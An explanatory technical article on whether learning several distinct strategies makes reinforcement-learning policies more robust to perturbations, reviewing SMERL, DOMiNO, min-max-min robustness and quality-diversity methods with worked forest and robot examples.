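# Whether learning several distinct strategies for one task makes a reinforcement-learning policy more robust to perturbations

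## What the question asks and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play strategy games and robots that handle objects. But the resulting behaviour is often brittle, and it can fail after a small change that the agent never encountered in training. One proposed remedy is to have the agent learn several distinct ways of doing the same task and switch when one stops working.

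*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a walk through a forest. Several paths lead to the far side. An agent trained in the ordinary way may memorise only the shortest path, and then it has nothing else to try if a tree falls across it. A person learning the same forest also finds and remembers longer paths, and takes one when the shortest is blocked. An agent that had learned several paths could do the same without having trained with fallen trees.

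Learning several paths is less obviously useful for a walking robot than it is in a forest. The robot's "paths" are gaits, and an unusual gait may work no better with a broken motor than the usual one. It is also unclear how the robot would find out which gait to use, or how many times it would fall in the process.

### Policies, returns and the pull towards one solution

The standard mathematical model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the agent is and how its body is placed), a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and transition dynamics. The dynamics, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history. In the forest, the state is the agent's position,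 an action is a step in some direction, the dynamics determine where the step lands, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the far edge and 0 otherwise. Real robots can rarely access the full state, so they work from observations such as camera images and joint readings.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability for each action in each state. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward that the policy collects in it is the return. Most algorithms discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

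$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Discounting makes the shortest path the best one. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a path of 20 steps gives a return of about 0.82 and a path of 25 steps about 0.78. The longer path also gets the agent across the forest, but its return is 5% lower.

A strategy is one recognisable way of doing the task, such as a route or a gait. It differs from a policy because two networks with quite different weights may produce the same path, and a single network can hold several strategies if it takes an extra input $z$ and behaves differently for each value of $z$. Researchers call such a network a latent-conditioned policy.

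Ordinary training ends with one strategy partly because most reinforcement-learning algorithms look for the single best policy, as Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) observe in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*. Maximising return favours dropping a path that earns 5% less than the best one.

Rewarding several strategies equally does little to make a policy keep them all. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) considers the case where every correct solution to a problem earns the same reward. The objective then reaches the same maximum however the policy divides its probability among the correct solutions, even if one solution gets all of it, so there is no incentive to keep the others.

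Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that maximising return actively pushes towards one solution. They strip the problem down to a policy that chooses directly among outcomes, choosing outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$. Call $a_i$ the advantage of that outcome, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under idealised gradient training (with the probabilities in the usual softmax form), the balance between two outcomes changes at the rate

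$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Each outcome's term is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so a more likely outcome tends to extend its lead. Suppose the agent takes a left-hand path 50% of the time, takes an equally short right-hand path 30% of the time, and gets lost the remaining 20%. The reward is 1 for either path and 0 for getting lost, so the average reward is 0.8 and each path has an advantage of 0.2. The left path's term is 0.10 and the right path's is 0.06. The left path's lead therefore grows even though the two paths are equally good, and the gap between the terms can widen as the left path becomes more likely.

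Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is a little strong for exact ties. As the agent stops getting lost, both advantages shrink towards zero and the push towards collapse weakens, so the collapse can be slow. Many algorithms also add a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, which works against the collapse.

Not all behaviour narrows at the same rate. *Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied large robot policies that had first learned by imitating demonstrations. Reinforcement learning made those policies' behaviour more uniform overall, but their successful runs became more varied. The usual task rewards treat all successes alike, so they give a policy no incentive to keep whatever variety remains.

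### Perturbations and the usual defences

A perturbation is a change to the environment or to the agent's body that was absent in training. The broader technical term is distribution shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift over a single step of interaction. The joint distribution of state, observation, action, next state and reward must differ between two situations because at least one of the mechanisms that generate those quantities has changed. A motor failure is a shift under this definition, but an agent reaching unfamiliar states merely because it is still learning is not.

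The same few kinds of perturbation recur across the experiments.

| Perturbation | What changes in the decision process |
|---|---|
| Obstacle on the route | The dynamics, in a few states only |
| Push or other outside force | The dynamics, often for a few moments |
| Failed or weakened motor | The effect of the agent's actions |
| Changed mass, gravity or friction | The dynamics, at almost every step |
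| Failed or noisy sensor | The observations; the world itself stays as it was |
| Moved goal | The reward, and sometimes the dynamics as well |

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, also includes delays between sensing and acting and changes in lighting or camera view. Most of these perturbations vary in severity (an obstacle can be a kerb or a wall), and experimenters usually increase it step by step until every method fails.

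Whether knowing several strategies helps depends largely on how widely a perturbation acts. An agent that knows ten paths can get around a fallen tree that blocks one, but it is no better off than an agent that knows one path when a flood blocks them all. Engineers call the second case a common-cause failure, in which one event disables every backup. Stronger gravity may be closer to the flood, since it affects every step of every gait. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect their method to help mainly with local changes that leave another nearly optimal route open.

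Robustness is how much of its return an agent keeps under a perturbation. A claim of robustness needs to name the perturbation, because an agent can be robust to pushes but perform badly when a sensor fails. Wibowo and colleagues argue that researchers should claim robustness only to the changes they tested.

The usual defences train the policy under perturbations. In domain randomisation, the simulator varies physical parameters such as friction or gravity between training episodes, so that one policy has to cope with the whole range. In adversarial training, a second learner applies the most damaging disturbances it can find within set limits, and the policy learns to withstand them. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand what may vary and by how much, whereas learning several strategies needs only the original environment. How the approaches compare in practice is a question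 for the experiments.

### Three different claims

"Diversity makes an agent more robust" can mean several things, and papers often slide from one to another.

The most basic claim is that at least one of the strategies the agent has learned still works after the change. An experimenter can check this by running every strategy in the changed environment and looking at the best score, without requiring the agent to choose among them. If every strategy fails, a better way of choosing won't help.

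Even if one of the learned strategies would work after a perturbation, the agent may not find it in time. A robot with a thousand stored gaits, one of which suits its broken leg, gains little if it must fall over several hundred times to find that gait. After a sudden push, an agent may hit the ground before it can compare any strategies. An agent can also switch strategies during an episode. *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that builds an archive of planning templates before deployment and draws on it to recover during a task. But switching requires a signal that the current strategy is failing and a rule for choosing the next one.

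Another claim is that varied behaviour in training makes a single policy more robust, even without switching between strategies. An agent that has wandered all over the forest has practised in many more places than one that always kept to the shortest path, so if something knocks it off course, it is more likely to land somewhere it has learned to handle. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) cites earlier work with a similar argument, that continued exploration throughout training can help an agent in situations it has not met. A fair test of this claim uses one policy, fixed before the perturbation, with no alternatives to switch to.

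Any combination of these claims can be true, so each needs its own evidence. A set of strategies may include one that still works after a perturbation, even if the agent cannot find it. Varied training may make a single policy more robust even if each separate strategy is fragile.

Diversity among the members of a team is also a separate matter, because the variation comes from other agents rather than from the environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) excludes such problems because the methods for them tend to be quite different.

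### Few-shot adaptation

Most experiments on sets of strategies use a test known as few-shot adaptation. It runs as follows.

1. The agent learns a set of strategies in the original environment, and training stops.
2. The experimenter changes the environment.
3. Each strategy runs in the changed environment for a small number of trial episodes.
4. The agent keeps the strategy with the highest return in those trials.
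5. The experimenter runs that strategy for further episodes and reports its average return.

No network weights change after step 1. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024), for example, tests simulated bodies, without retraining, against hurdles, a failing knee motor, altered gravity and altered friction.

The number of trials used to choose a strategy varies a good deal. Kumar and colleagues give each of five strategies one trial episode and then run the winner five more times. In *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one episode per policy is enough for a simulated running robot because the environment is deterministic, so a second run would repeat the first. Zahavy and colleagues give each of ten policies ten trial episodes, for a total of a hundred compared with Kumar's five, and then run the best policy for forty more. The difference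 would matter for a robot that risks damage with every fall.

The selected policy is scored again on fresh episodes at the end because the highest of several trial scores tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose we run five identical copies of a policy for one episode each, and the policy's returns are normally distributed across episodes. The best of the five scores will on average be more than one standard deviation above the policy's true mean. Scoring that copy again on new episodes removes this bias.

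Zero-shot robustness, meaning robustness with no trials in the changed environment, is a stricter requirement than few-shot adaptation. Kirk and colleagues define the zero-shot setting as one that allows neither training in the test environment nor any data from it. They consider this setting especially relevant because current algorithms often need too much experience, or are too unsafe, to keep learning once deployed. Few-shot adaptation is not zero-shot, even though the networks stay frozen, because the trial episodes supply information about the changed environment and the agent's later behaviour depends on it. Few-shot and zero-shot scores therefore measure different abilities, and comparing them directly favours the agent that had the trials.

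The test also assumes that the perturbation lasts long enough for the trials to be informative, that the agent survives its failed attempts and restarts from a comparable position, and that it has a measure of its own return. A simulator provides this measure automatically, but a robot in a collapsed building may not have it.

A good few-shot score can have more than one cause. The strategies may have helped because they differ in the way the training was designed to produce. But training is partly random, so policies trained separately on the same task will differ somewhat even without a reward for being different, and one of them may happen to suit the new conditions. The trials are also an advantage, since an agent with only one fixed policy can't use them. To separate these causes, an experimenter needs a comparison set with the same numbers of policies and trials but no reward for being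 different. Kumar and colleagues include a version of this control, with five settings of a shared network that learn from the task reward alone, and Zahavy and colleagues include one with ten policies. If the diverse set does no better than such a control, the benefit came from having several policies and a chance to try them.

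## Why a set of strategies can survive changes that defeat any single one

In the forest, several paths seem obviously safer than one. Kumar and colleagues try to prove the stronger claim that an agent can prepare for a family of changed environments, without seeing any of them, by learning every strategy that works nearly as well as the best one in training. Their proof covers a fairly narrow family of changes and requires far more strategies than anyone trains in practice. A weaker version of the argument avoids both problems.

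### The objective

Call the training environment $M$, and let $S_{\text{test}}$ be the collection of changed environments $M'$ that the agent might face. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ in $M'$ is $R_{M'}(\pi)$. Kumar and colleagues look for the set of policies $\bar\Pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\bar\Pi}\ \min_{M' \in S_{\text{test}}}\ \max_{\pi \in \bar\Pi}\ R_{M'}(\pi)$$

For each changed environment, the formula takes the highest return that any policy in the set earns there. The lowest of these returns is the set's score, and the best set is the one with the highest score.

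The forest example still has its 20-step and 25-step paths, now called left and right, but it also has a 60-step road around the outside. Rewards and discounting are unchanged, and the agent gets no reward if a tree stops it.

| Strategy | No fallen tree | Tree on left path | Tree on right path | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Right path | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
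| Road | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Better of left and right | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

An agent that can prepare only one strategy should take the road if it cares about the worst case. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) write this standard problem in robust reinforcement learning as maximising a single policy's return under the least favourable dynamics. They consider such solutions overly pessimistic, and here the agent walks 60 steps even when no tree has fallen. An agent that can prepare two strategies should learn the two forest paths, although each alone scores 0 in the worst case. It does better because it can choose its path after the tree has fallen instead of before.

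Whether a set of strategies survives depends on which changes are in $S_{\text{test}}$. If trees can block both the left and right forest paths on the same day, a set with only those two paths scores 0, and any good set has to include the road.

The formula also doesn't penalize large sets. Adding a policy can never lower a set's score, so the set of all policies is always a solution unless something limits the number, as one conference reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper pointed out. The same reviewer objected that the submitted version summed returns over the test environments, where the formula now takes the minimum. A set that does very well in most environments can have a high sum even if it fails completely in a few.

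The inner maximum is also an idealisation, because it is the result the agent would get if it always found the best strategy in its set without needing any trials to do so. Choosing a strategy after a few trials only approximates this.

### From unseen environments to near-optimal policies

The agent cannot compute this objective, because it has never seen the test environments. Kumar and colleagues get around the difficulty by considering only test environments that are related to the training environment in a particular way. Write $\pi^*_M$ for the best policy in training and $\pi^*_{M'}$ for the best policy after the change. The *MDP robustness set* (MDP stands for Markov decision process) contains every environment $M'$ that meets two conditions:

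- **Nearly best before.** The policy that is best after the change already earned within $\epsilon$ of the best return in training: $R_M(\pi^*_M) - R_M(\pi^*_{M'}) \le \epsilon$.
- **Same trajectories.** That policy produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities, in $M'$ as in $M$.

The *policy robustness set* contains every deterministic policy whose return in the training environment is within $\epsilon$ of the best. An agent could in principle find all of these policies without leaving that environment. Four propositions then reduce the problem of handling unseen environments to one that a training algorithm can work on.

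1. For each environment in the MDP robustness set, the best policy belongs to the policy robustness set.
2. Each policy in the policy robustness set is the best policy for some environment in the MDP robustness set.
3. If the test environments are exactly the MDP robustness set, the original objective has the same solution as a new one that involves only the training environment. The new objective looks for a set in which, for each near-optimal policy, some member is likely to produce that policy's trajectories.
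4. If the latent input $z$ can take enough values, the new objective has the same solution as maximising the mutual information $I(\tau; z)$ between a trajectory $\tau$ and $z$, while keeping every strategy within $\epsilon$ of the best return.

Mutual information measures how much an observer learns about $z$ by watching a trajectory, so it is high when each value of $z$ produces its own recognisable behaviour. Kumar and colleagues' training algorithm, SMERL, approximates this last problem.

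If all four propositions hold, an agent that has learned every near-optimal policy in training also has an optimal policy for each environment in the MDP robustness set.

### What the proofs establish

Proposition 1 is true by definition, because the MDP robustness set contains only environments whose best policy was nearly best in training. Its practical value therefore depends on whether actual perturbations belong to that set, which no proof can settle.

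Proposition 2 assumes that environments can be constructed freely. The published proof multiplies the transition probabilities by a ratio of two policies' action probabilities, which is undefined wherever two deterministic policies choose different actions. A different construction avoids this problem. It leaves the environment unchanged for the actions a given near-optimal policy takes and heavily penalizes every other action. That policy is then the best one, and its trajectories are the same as before. In the forest, this means dropping a tree across every path except one. Such an environment may never occur, so an agent that faces only ordinary accidents may not need most of the near-optimal policies.

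Proposition 3 replaces return with likelihood, which works if the set can reproduce every near-optimal policy exactly. With fewer strategies, the two measures can disagree. A strategy that takes two harmless steps in the opposite order never produces the target trajectory, so its likelihood is zero, but it may still earn the full return. A strategy that copies the target but steps off a cliff 5% of the time has a high likelihood despite the falls. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in a remark after the proofs that a small set would need a measure of distance between trajectories, which their theory doesn't provide.

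Proposition 4 has the most demanding assumptions. Its proof assumes deterministic dynamics and at least as many values of $z$ as there are near-optimal policies. On a 10-by-10 grid, there are 48,620 equally short routes from one corner to the opposite one. More than $10^{48}$ deterministic policies produce each route, because a policy also specifies an action in every square it never visits. Even if we count only the routes, the requirement far exceeds the five values of $z$ that Kumar and colleagues used for their simulated running and walking robots.

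Coverage may not keep improving as $z$ takes more values. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses methods that maximise the mutual information between $z$ and the visited states, without any task reward. In an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, up to $|A|^{|S|}$ distinct policies can each be optimal for some reward, but these methods learn at most $|S|$ distinct strategies, barring exact ties. Any further values of $z$ only duplicate them. The proof shows that every strategy's distribution of visited states must be equally far from the average distribution, and the average cannot satisfy this requirement for more than $|S|$ distinct strategies at once.

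The limit does not apply directly to SMERL, which is restricted to near-optimal policies. But SMERL estimates mutual information from individual states rather than whole trajectories, so it may produce duplicates for a similar reason.

A more modest guarantee needs none of this machinery. Suppose that every strategy $\pi_i$ in a set earns within $\epsilon$ of the best return in training, and that a perturbation leaves at least one strategy's trajectories and rewards unchanged. That strategy earns exactly what it earned in training, so

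$$\max_i R_{M'}(\pi_i) \ \ge\ R_M(\pi^*_M) - \epsilon$$

To survive a perturbation, the set needs only one strategy that the perturbation does not affect. It does not have to contain the best policy for the new environment or every near-optimal policy from the old one, and the dynamics may be random. The set's robustness therefore depends on how likely it is to contain an unaffected strategy.

### Which perturbations meet the conditions

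A small obstacle with a short detour meets both of Kumar and colleagues' conditions. For their simulated robots, they set $\epsilon$ to 10% of the best return. In the forest, this would be about 0.08, so any path of up to 30 steps would count as near-optimal. If a tree blocks the 20-step path, the 25-step path becomes the best one. That path was already near-optimal without the tree, and the agent takes the same steps along it as before.

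If trees block both forest paths, the road is the only strategy that could still work. But its return in training falls well short of the required return, so an agent trained with this value of $\epsilon$ would have had to discard it.

A lasting change in gravity causes a different problem, because the same-trajectories condition then fails for practically any gait. Under stronger gravity, a robot's foot lands earlier and in a different place even if the motors do exactly the same thing, so the best gait under the new gravity would not trace the same trajectory under the old one.

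| Perturbation | Was the new best policy nearly best in training? | Does it produce the same trajectories in both environments? |
|---|---|---|
| Small obstacle with a short way round | Yes | Yes |
| Obstacle that forces a long detour | No | Yes |
| Moved goal | Usually not | Yes, if only the reward changes |
| Failed motor | Sometimes | Only if the gait does not use that motor |
| Brief, weak push on a joint | Often | Only approximately |
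| Lasting change of gravity | Sometimes | No |

Kumar and colleagues count weak pushes and short motor failures as meeting their definition, but the pushes strictly do not, because they act on the same joint at the same moment whatever the robot is doing and usually alter every gait's trajectory at least slightly. The theory can cover such pushes only if small differences in trajectory lead to small differences in return, which is doubtful for a robot about to fall over.

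SMERL assumes that the best policy in a new setting was also close to the best in training. In an appendix on when SMERL fails, Kumar and colleagues state that it will not be robust when this assumption is false. They expect the assumption to hold for local changes to a robot's surroundings, and for recommender systems with many possible actions if only a few items change.

To test their account, they applied increasingly strong forces to a simulated walking robot. For each force, they measured how far the best policy under that force fell short of the best return in the original environment, which is the gap in the nearly-best condition. As this gap grew, SMERL's return under the force fell. The theory predicts this, but stronger forces also disturb the trajectories more, so the test does not show which of the two conditions was responsible.

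Another reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper suspected that the test environments had been designed to suit the method, and wondered how often the assumption would hold in more realistic problems. The reviewer also questioned how much the method improves on training directly on the perturbations, if it works only when the new environment is fairly similar to the old one.

### Independent failures and common causes

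Suppose each strategy fails under 20% of random perturbations. If the failures are independent, three strategies all fail with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, or once in 125 perturbations on average.

Now suppose instead that 10% of perturbations defeat every strategy at once, and that under the remaining 90% each strategy fails independently with probability 1/9. Each strategy taken alone still fails 20% of the time, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2$. But the probability that all three fail is now

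$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

which is more than twelve times as high as in the independent case.

| Number of strategies | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, with a common cause | A strategy picked at random fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.111 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.100 | 0.2 |

The common cause keeps the failure rate from falling below 10%. Two strategies bring it close to that limit, and adding more after the third barely helps. An experimenter who tested each strategy separately would find a 20% failure rate in both cases, and so could not tell whether the set was worth having.

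For diversity to make a set more robust, then, its members must fail under different perturbations. It can even be worth accepting weaker strategies to get this. Three strategies that each fail independently 40% of the time will all fail together 6.4% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the common-cause set, whose members each fail only 20% of the time. This suggests that a very strict near-optimality constraint could make a set less robust. It isn't a reason to drop the constraint altogether, because weaker strategies may also earn less reward when they do work.

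Strategies that look different can still fail under the same change. The 48,620 shortest routes across the grid all begin by entering one of the two squares next to the starting corner, so fallen trees on those two squares would block them all. Several gaits may likewise depend on the same knee. In Kumar and colleagues' walking test, the best of five strategies scored 894 without a push, but under a strong push none of the five scored more than 122.

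The last column of the table shows why selection matters. An agent that picks one of three strategies at random fails with probability $(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2$, whether or not the failures are independent. Adding strategies with the same failure rate does not change this average, so the whole benefit comes from picking a strategy that works in the changed environment.

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, note that randomly mixing the best policy in a set with a worse one does worse than using the best policy alone. *AutoQD* (2025) presents a method that builds diverse sets of policies automatically, and includes an example with simulated bodies whose mass changes. The paper treats it as natural that many policies in a diverse set do badly after a substantial change, as long as some do much better than the rest. A set's average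 return is therefore a poor guide to its value to an agent that can choose well among the policies, and its best return overstates its value to an agent that can't.

### How many strategies are enough

If at most $\Gamma$ trees can fall, an agent with $\Gamma + 1$ paths that share no ground will always have at least one open, because each tree can block at most one path. If all the paths cross the same bridge, a single tree there can block them all.

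Operations researchers have studied a general form of this problem under the names min-max-min robustness and K-adaptability. A planner prepares $K$ solutions in advance, waits until the true objective function is known, and then uses the best one. *Approximation Guarantees for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (Kurtz, 2021) gives the example of a network in which any component may fail. A single solution becomes useless if one of its components fails, but a well-chosen set contains a usable solution for each failure where possible.

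Finding the best set of strategies is hard. Goerigk, Kurtz and Poss (2019), in *Min-Max-Min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Discrete Budgeted Uncertainty*, studied the case where at most $\Gamma$ cost components turn out higher than expected, which closely resembles the fallen trees. They showed that finding the best set is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) for many tasks that are easy when the planner needs only one solution. Even approximating the best set is hard in general, so a neural network trained on a robot's reward probably won't find the best five gaits.

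The number of solutions needed depends on what can change. Kurtz (2024) proves in *Bounding the Optimal Number of Policies for Robust K-Adaptability* that when only the objective is uncertain, a planner needs at most one more solution than there are uncertain quantities. The theorem requires the possible values of those quantities to form a convex set (one with no gaps or dents) and the cost to be a concave function of them. If the change can make some solutions infeasible, the bound may grow exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities. A new reward resembles the first case because it changes only what each route is worth, whereas a fallen tree is closer to the second because it makes some routes impossible.

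This may be why the clearest results in reinforcement learning concern changed rewards. Zahavy and colleagues use the same max-min-max objective as Kumar and colleagues, but keep the dynamics fixed and vary only the reward. The reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi$ of $d$ known features, such as the kinds of item an agent can pick up. For each policy, the agent stores a vector $\psi$ of the average total of each feature the policy collects, discounted over time. Once the agent knows the new weights $w$, it can compute each policy's return as $w \cdot \psi$ and pick the best policy without running any trials.

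Zahavy and colleagues' algorithm builds the set one policy at a time. It computes the reward on which the current set does worst, then adds a new policy trained for that reward. They prove that the worst-case score rises with every addition until no single further policy could raise it. The policies also behave quite differently from one another, although the algorithm doesn't directly reward difference.

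In a grid world with 500 randomly drawn rewards, four of these policies reached an average return that two simpler ways of picking training rewards needed seven and nine policies to match. The simpler sets were also varied, so variety alone doesn't explain the advantage, which came from choosing policies to cover the set's weaknesses.

Zahavy and colleagues also found a limit on how well a set of policies can do in the worst case. Suppose each feature marks one kind of square, so that $\psi$ gives the share of time spent on each kind and the shares add up to 1. If every kind of square has a reward of $-1/\sqrt{d}$, every policy scores $-1/\sqrt{d}$. This is a common-cause failure that affects all policies equally, so no set of policies can have a better worst-case score, however large or varied the set is.

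An agent can get more out of a small set if it combines the policies within an episode. In generalised policy improvement, the agent estimates the return from taking each possible action in its current state and then following each stored policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, prove that with $n$ features, $n$ policies can be enough to collect the maximum total reward for every choice of feature weights. Each policy must collect one feature without touching the others, which generally requires deterministic dynamics. The guarantee also doesn't cover how long the agent takes. In Alver and Precup's experiments, three earlier ways of building diverse sets, including two by Zahavy and coauthors, failed to collect the maximum for every choice of weights.

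These methods rely on predictions learned under the original dynamics. If a motor fails, the stored estimates may be wrong for every policy. Nikulski and colleagues extend the theory to changed dynamics and bound how much return the agent can lose, even if it knows the new dynamics. One term of their bound is

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^3}\ \max_{q}\ \kappa_{pq}$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector, and $\kappa_{pq}$, between 0 and 2, bounds the difference between the new next-state probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $q$ that a stored policy was trained for. The formula takes a maximum over the stored policies because any of them may determine the next action, so one with badly outdated predictions can mislead the agent. If all the policies were trained in one environment, a change in the dynamics increases $\kappa$ for all of them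 at once.

The bound is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this term exceeds the largest possible loss once $\kappa$ passes about 0.0001. $\kappa$ reflects the biggest change in any state, even a state the agent could easily avoid. A single fallen tree raises $\kappa$ to its maximum of 2, although the agent loses only 0.04 of its return by taking the detour.

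## How distinct strategies are trained without losing performance

A set of strategies is useful only if its members differ and each still does the task well. These requirements conflict. Rewarding only the task tends to produce copies of one solution, while rewarding only difference can produce robots that move distinctively but make no progress. When Kumar and colleagues tested DIAYN, an earlier method that ignores the task reward, its strategies varied a lot but only occasionally solved the task. Methods that use both rewards vary in how they measure difference and how they keep it from reducing performance.

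### Rewarding recognisable behaviour

Kumar and colleagues build SMERL on a latent-conditioned policy. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws $z$ at random from a small fixed set and keeps it until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, takes a visited state $s$ and estimates the probability $q(z \mid s)$ that strategy $z$ produced it. The diversity reward for reaching that state is

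$$\tilde r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing $z$ in the first place. With five equally likely strategies, $p(z)$ is 0.2. A state that all five visit equally often gives $q = 0.2$ and a reward of 0. A state that only the current strategy visits gives a $q$ close to 1 and a reward close to 1.61, and a state typical of the other strategies gives a negative reward. Each strategy therefore earns more by going where the others do not. The average of $\tilde r$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between $z$ and the visited states, so it can stand in for the objective in the theory.

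SMERL adds this reward to the task reward $r$ only when the strategy is already doing well:

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + c\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[R \ge R^* - \epsilon\right]\tilde r$$

Here $R$ is the strategy's return, $R^*$ is the best known return, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The bracketed term acts as a gate, equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw $z$ and run its strategy for one episode.
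2. Compute $\tilde r$ for every visited state from the discriminator's output.
3. Add up the task rewards. If the total is within $\epsilon$ of the best known return, add the bonus to each step's reward. Otherwise use the task reward alone.
4. Update the policy to collect more of the resulting reward, and update the discriminator to predict $z$ more accurately.

With $c = 10$, the value that Kumar and colleagues used for their simulated robots, five strategies can each earn a bonus of up to 16 per step for being recognisable, whereas their best walking strategy earned about 4.5 per step for walking. Once a strategy's return passes the threshold, the bonus can therefore outweigh the task reward until the return drops back below the threshold and the bonus disappears. We expect such strategies to settle near the threshold rather than near the best return.

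The gate also doesn't guarantee near-optimal strategies, because it only withholds a bonus. In one training run, the five walking strategies had returns of 894, 855, 794, 854 and 856 in the original environment, so the weakest was 11% below the best. Returns were more uneven for a simulated cheetah whose reward was minus its distance from a goal. Its best strategy scored −72 and its worst −133.

The diversity reward also has a ceiling. If two forest paths run a metre apart and the discriminator can always tell which one the agent is on, both earn the full bonus. Moving them further apart earns nothing more, although one fallen tree might block both. The discriminator can also rely on differences that don't matter. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) used DIAYN to prepare robot arms for tasks such as pressing a button. The discriminator could tell the strategies apart by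 their joint angles as the arm moved through empty space, even though they did nothing different to the object.

### Pushing strategies apart

DOMiNO, Zahavy and colleagues' method, measures how far apart strategies are instead of whether a network can recognise them. It summarises strategy $i$ by $\psi^i$, the average of the features $\phi(s,a)$ over the states and actions that occur under that strategy. For a simulated body, the features are the positions and velocities of its joints, so a robot standing on its left leg has a different average from one standing on its right.

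DOMiNO looks for the set of strategies that solves

$$\max\ \tfrac12 \sum_i \min_{j \ne i} \lVert \psi^i - \psi^j \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^i \ge \alpha v^* \ \text{for every } i$$

where $v^i$ is the average task reward of strategy $i$, $v^*$ is the best achievable average, and $\alpha$ is a fraction such as 0.9. Only the distance to the nearest neighbour counts, so a set of nine near-copies and one outlier scores badly.

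A reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a reward for each step, which Zahavy and colleagues obtain by differentiating the objective. If $j^*$ is the nearest neighbour of strategy $i$, the diversity reward is

$$r_d^i(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot (\psi^i - \psi^{j^*})$$

If two standing strategies differ only in how high they hold the left foot, on average 0.3 for one and 0.2 for the other, the first earns a reward of 0.1 times the height of its left foot at each step. Lifting the foot higher increases the difference between the averages, which increases the reward for lifting it. A small accidental difference can therefore grow into a separate way of standing. However, averages lose some information, because two strategies that pass through the same states in a different order can have the same $\psi$.

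To keep each strategy above $\alpha v^*$, DOMiNO gives it a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the task reward. If the strategy's average task reward falls below the limit, the weight rises. If the strategy is safely above the limit, the weight falls and the diversity reward has more influence. In practice, the reward takes the form

$$r^i = \sigma(\lambda_i)\, r + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\lambda_i)\bigr)\, r_d^i$$

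where $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier and the function $\sigma$ keeps the weights between 0 and 1. The mechanism works like a thermostat, adding task reward when performance drops and removing it when performance recovers.

A variant of DOMiNO lets the user choose how different the strategies should be. It multiplies the diversity reward by

$$1 - \left(\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_0}\right)^3$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance from strategy $i$ to its nearest neighbour and $\ell_0$ is the chosen distance. At half the chosen distance, the push is at 88% of full strength. At $\ell_0$ it is zero, so the strategies can concentrate on the task, and beyond $\ell_0$ it is negative and pulls them back together. Zahavy and colleagues borrowed the idea from the Van der Waals forces that hold atoms at regular spacings in a crystal.

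With $\alpha$ at 0.9, training produced ten strategies that made a simulated two-legged body stand on both legs, stand on either leg with the other raised in front or behind, spread its legs, or stamp. The choice of features affects how the strategies differ. Features learned by the network worked nearly as well as hand-picked joint readings. Strategies trained on learned features had a diversity score of 1.01 when measured by joint readings, compared with 1.21 for strategies trained on joint readings.

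### Filling a map of behaviours

Quality-diversity methods take a different approach, in which policies compete only with others that behave similarly. The best-known example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the space of behaviour descriptors into cells and stores at most one policy in each. One iteration has four steps:

1. **Copy.** Pick a stored policy at random and copy its network weights.
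2. **Mutate.** Add small random changes to the copy.
3. **Evaluate.** Run the new policy and record its return and its behaviour descriptor.
4. **Keep the best.** Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower return, store the new policy there. Otherwise discard it.

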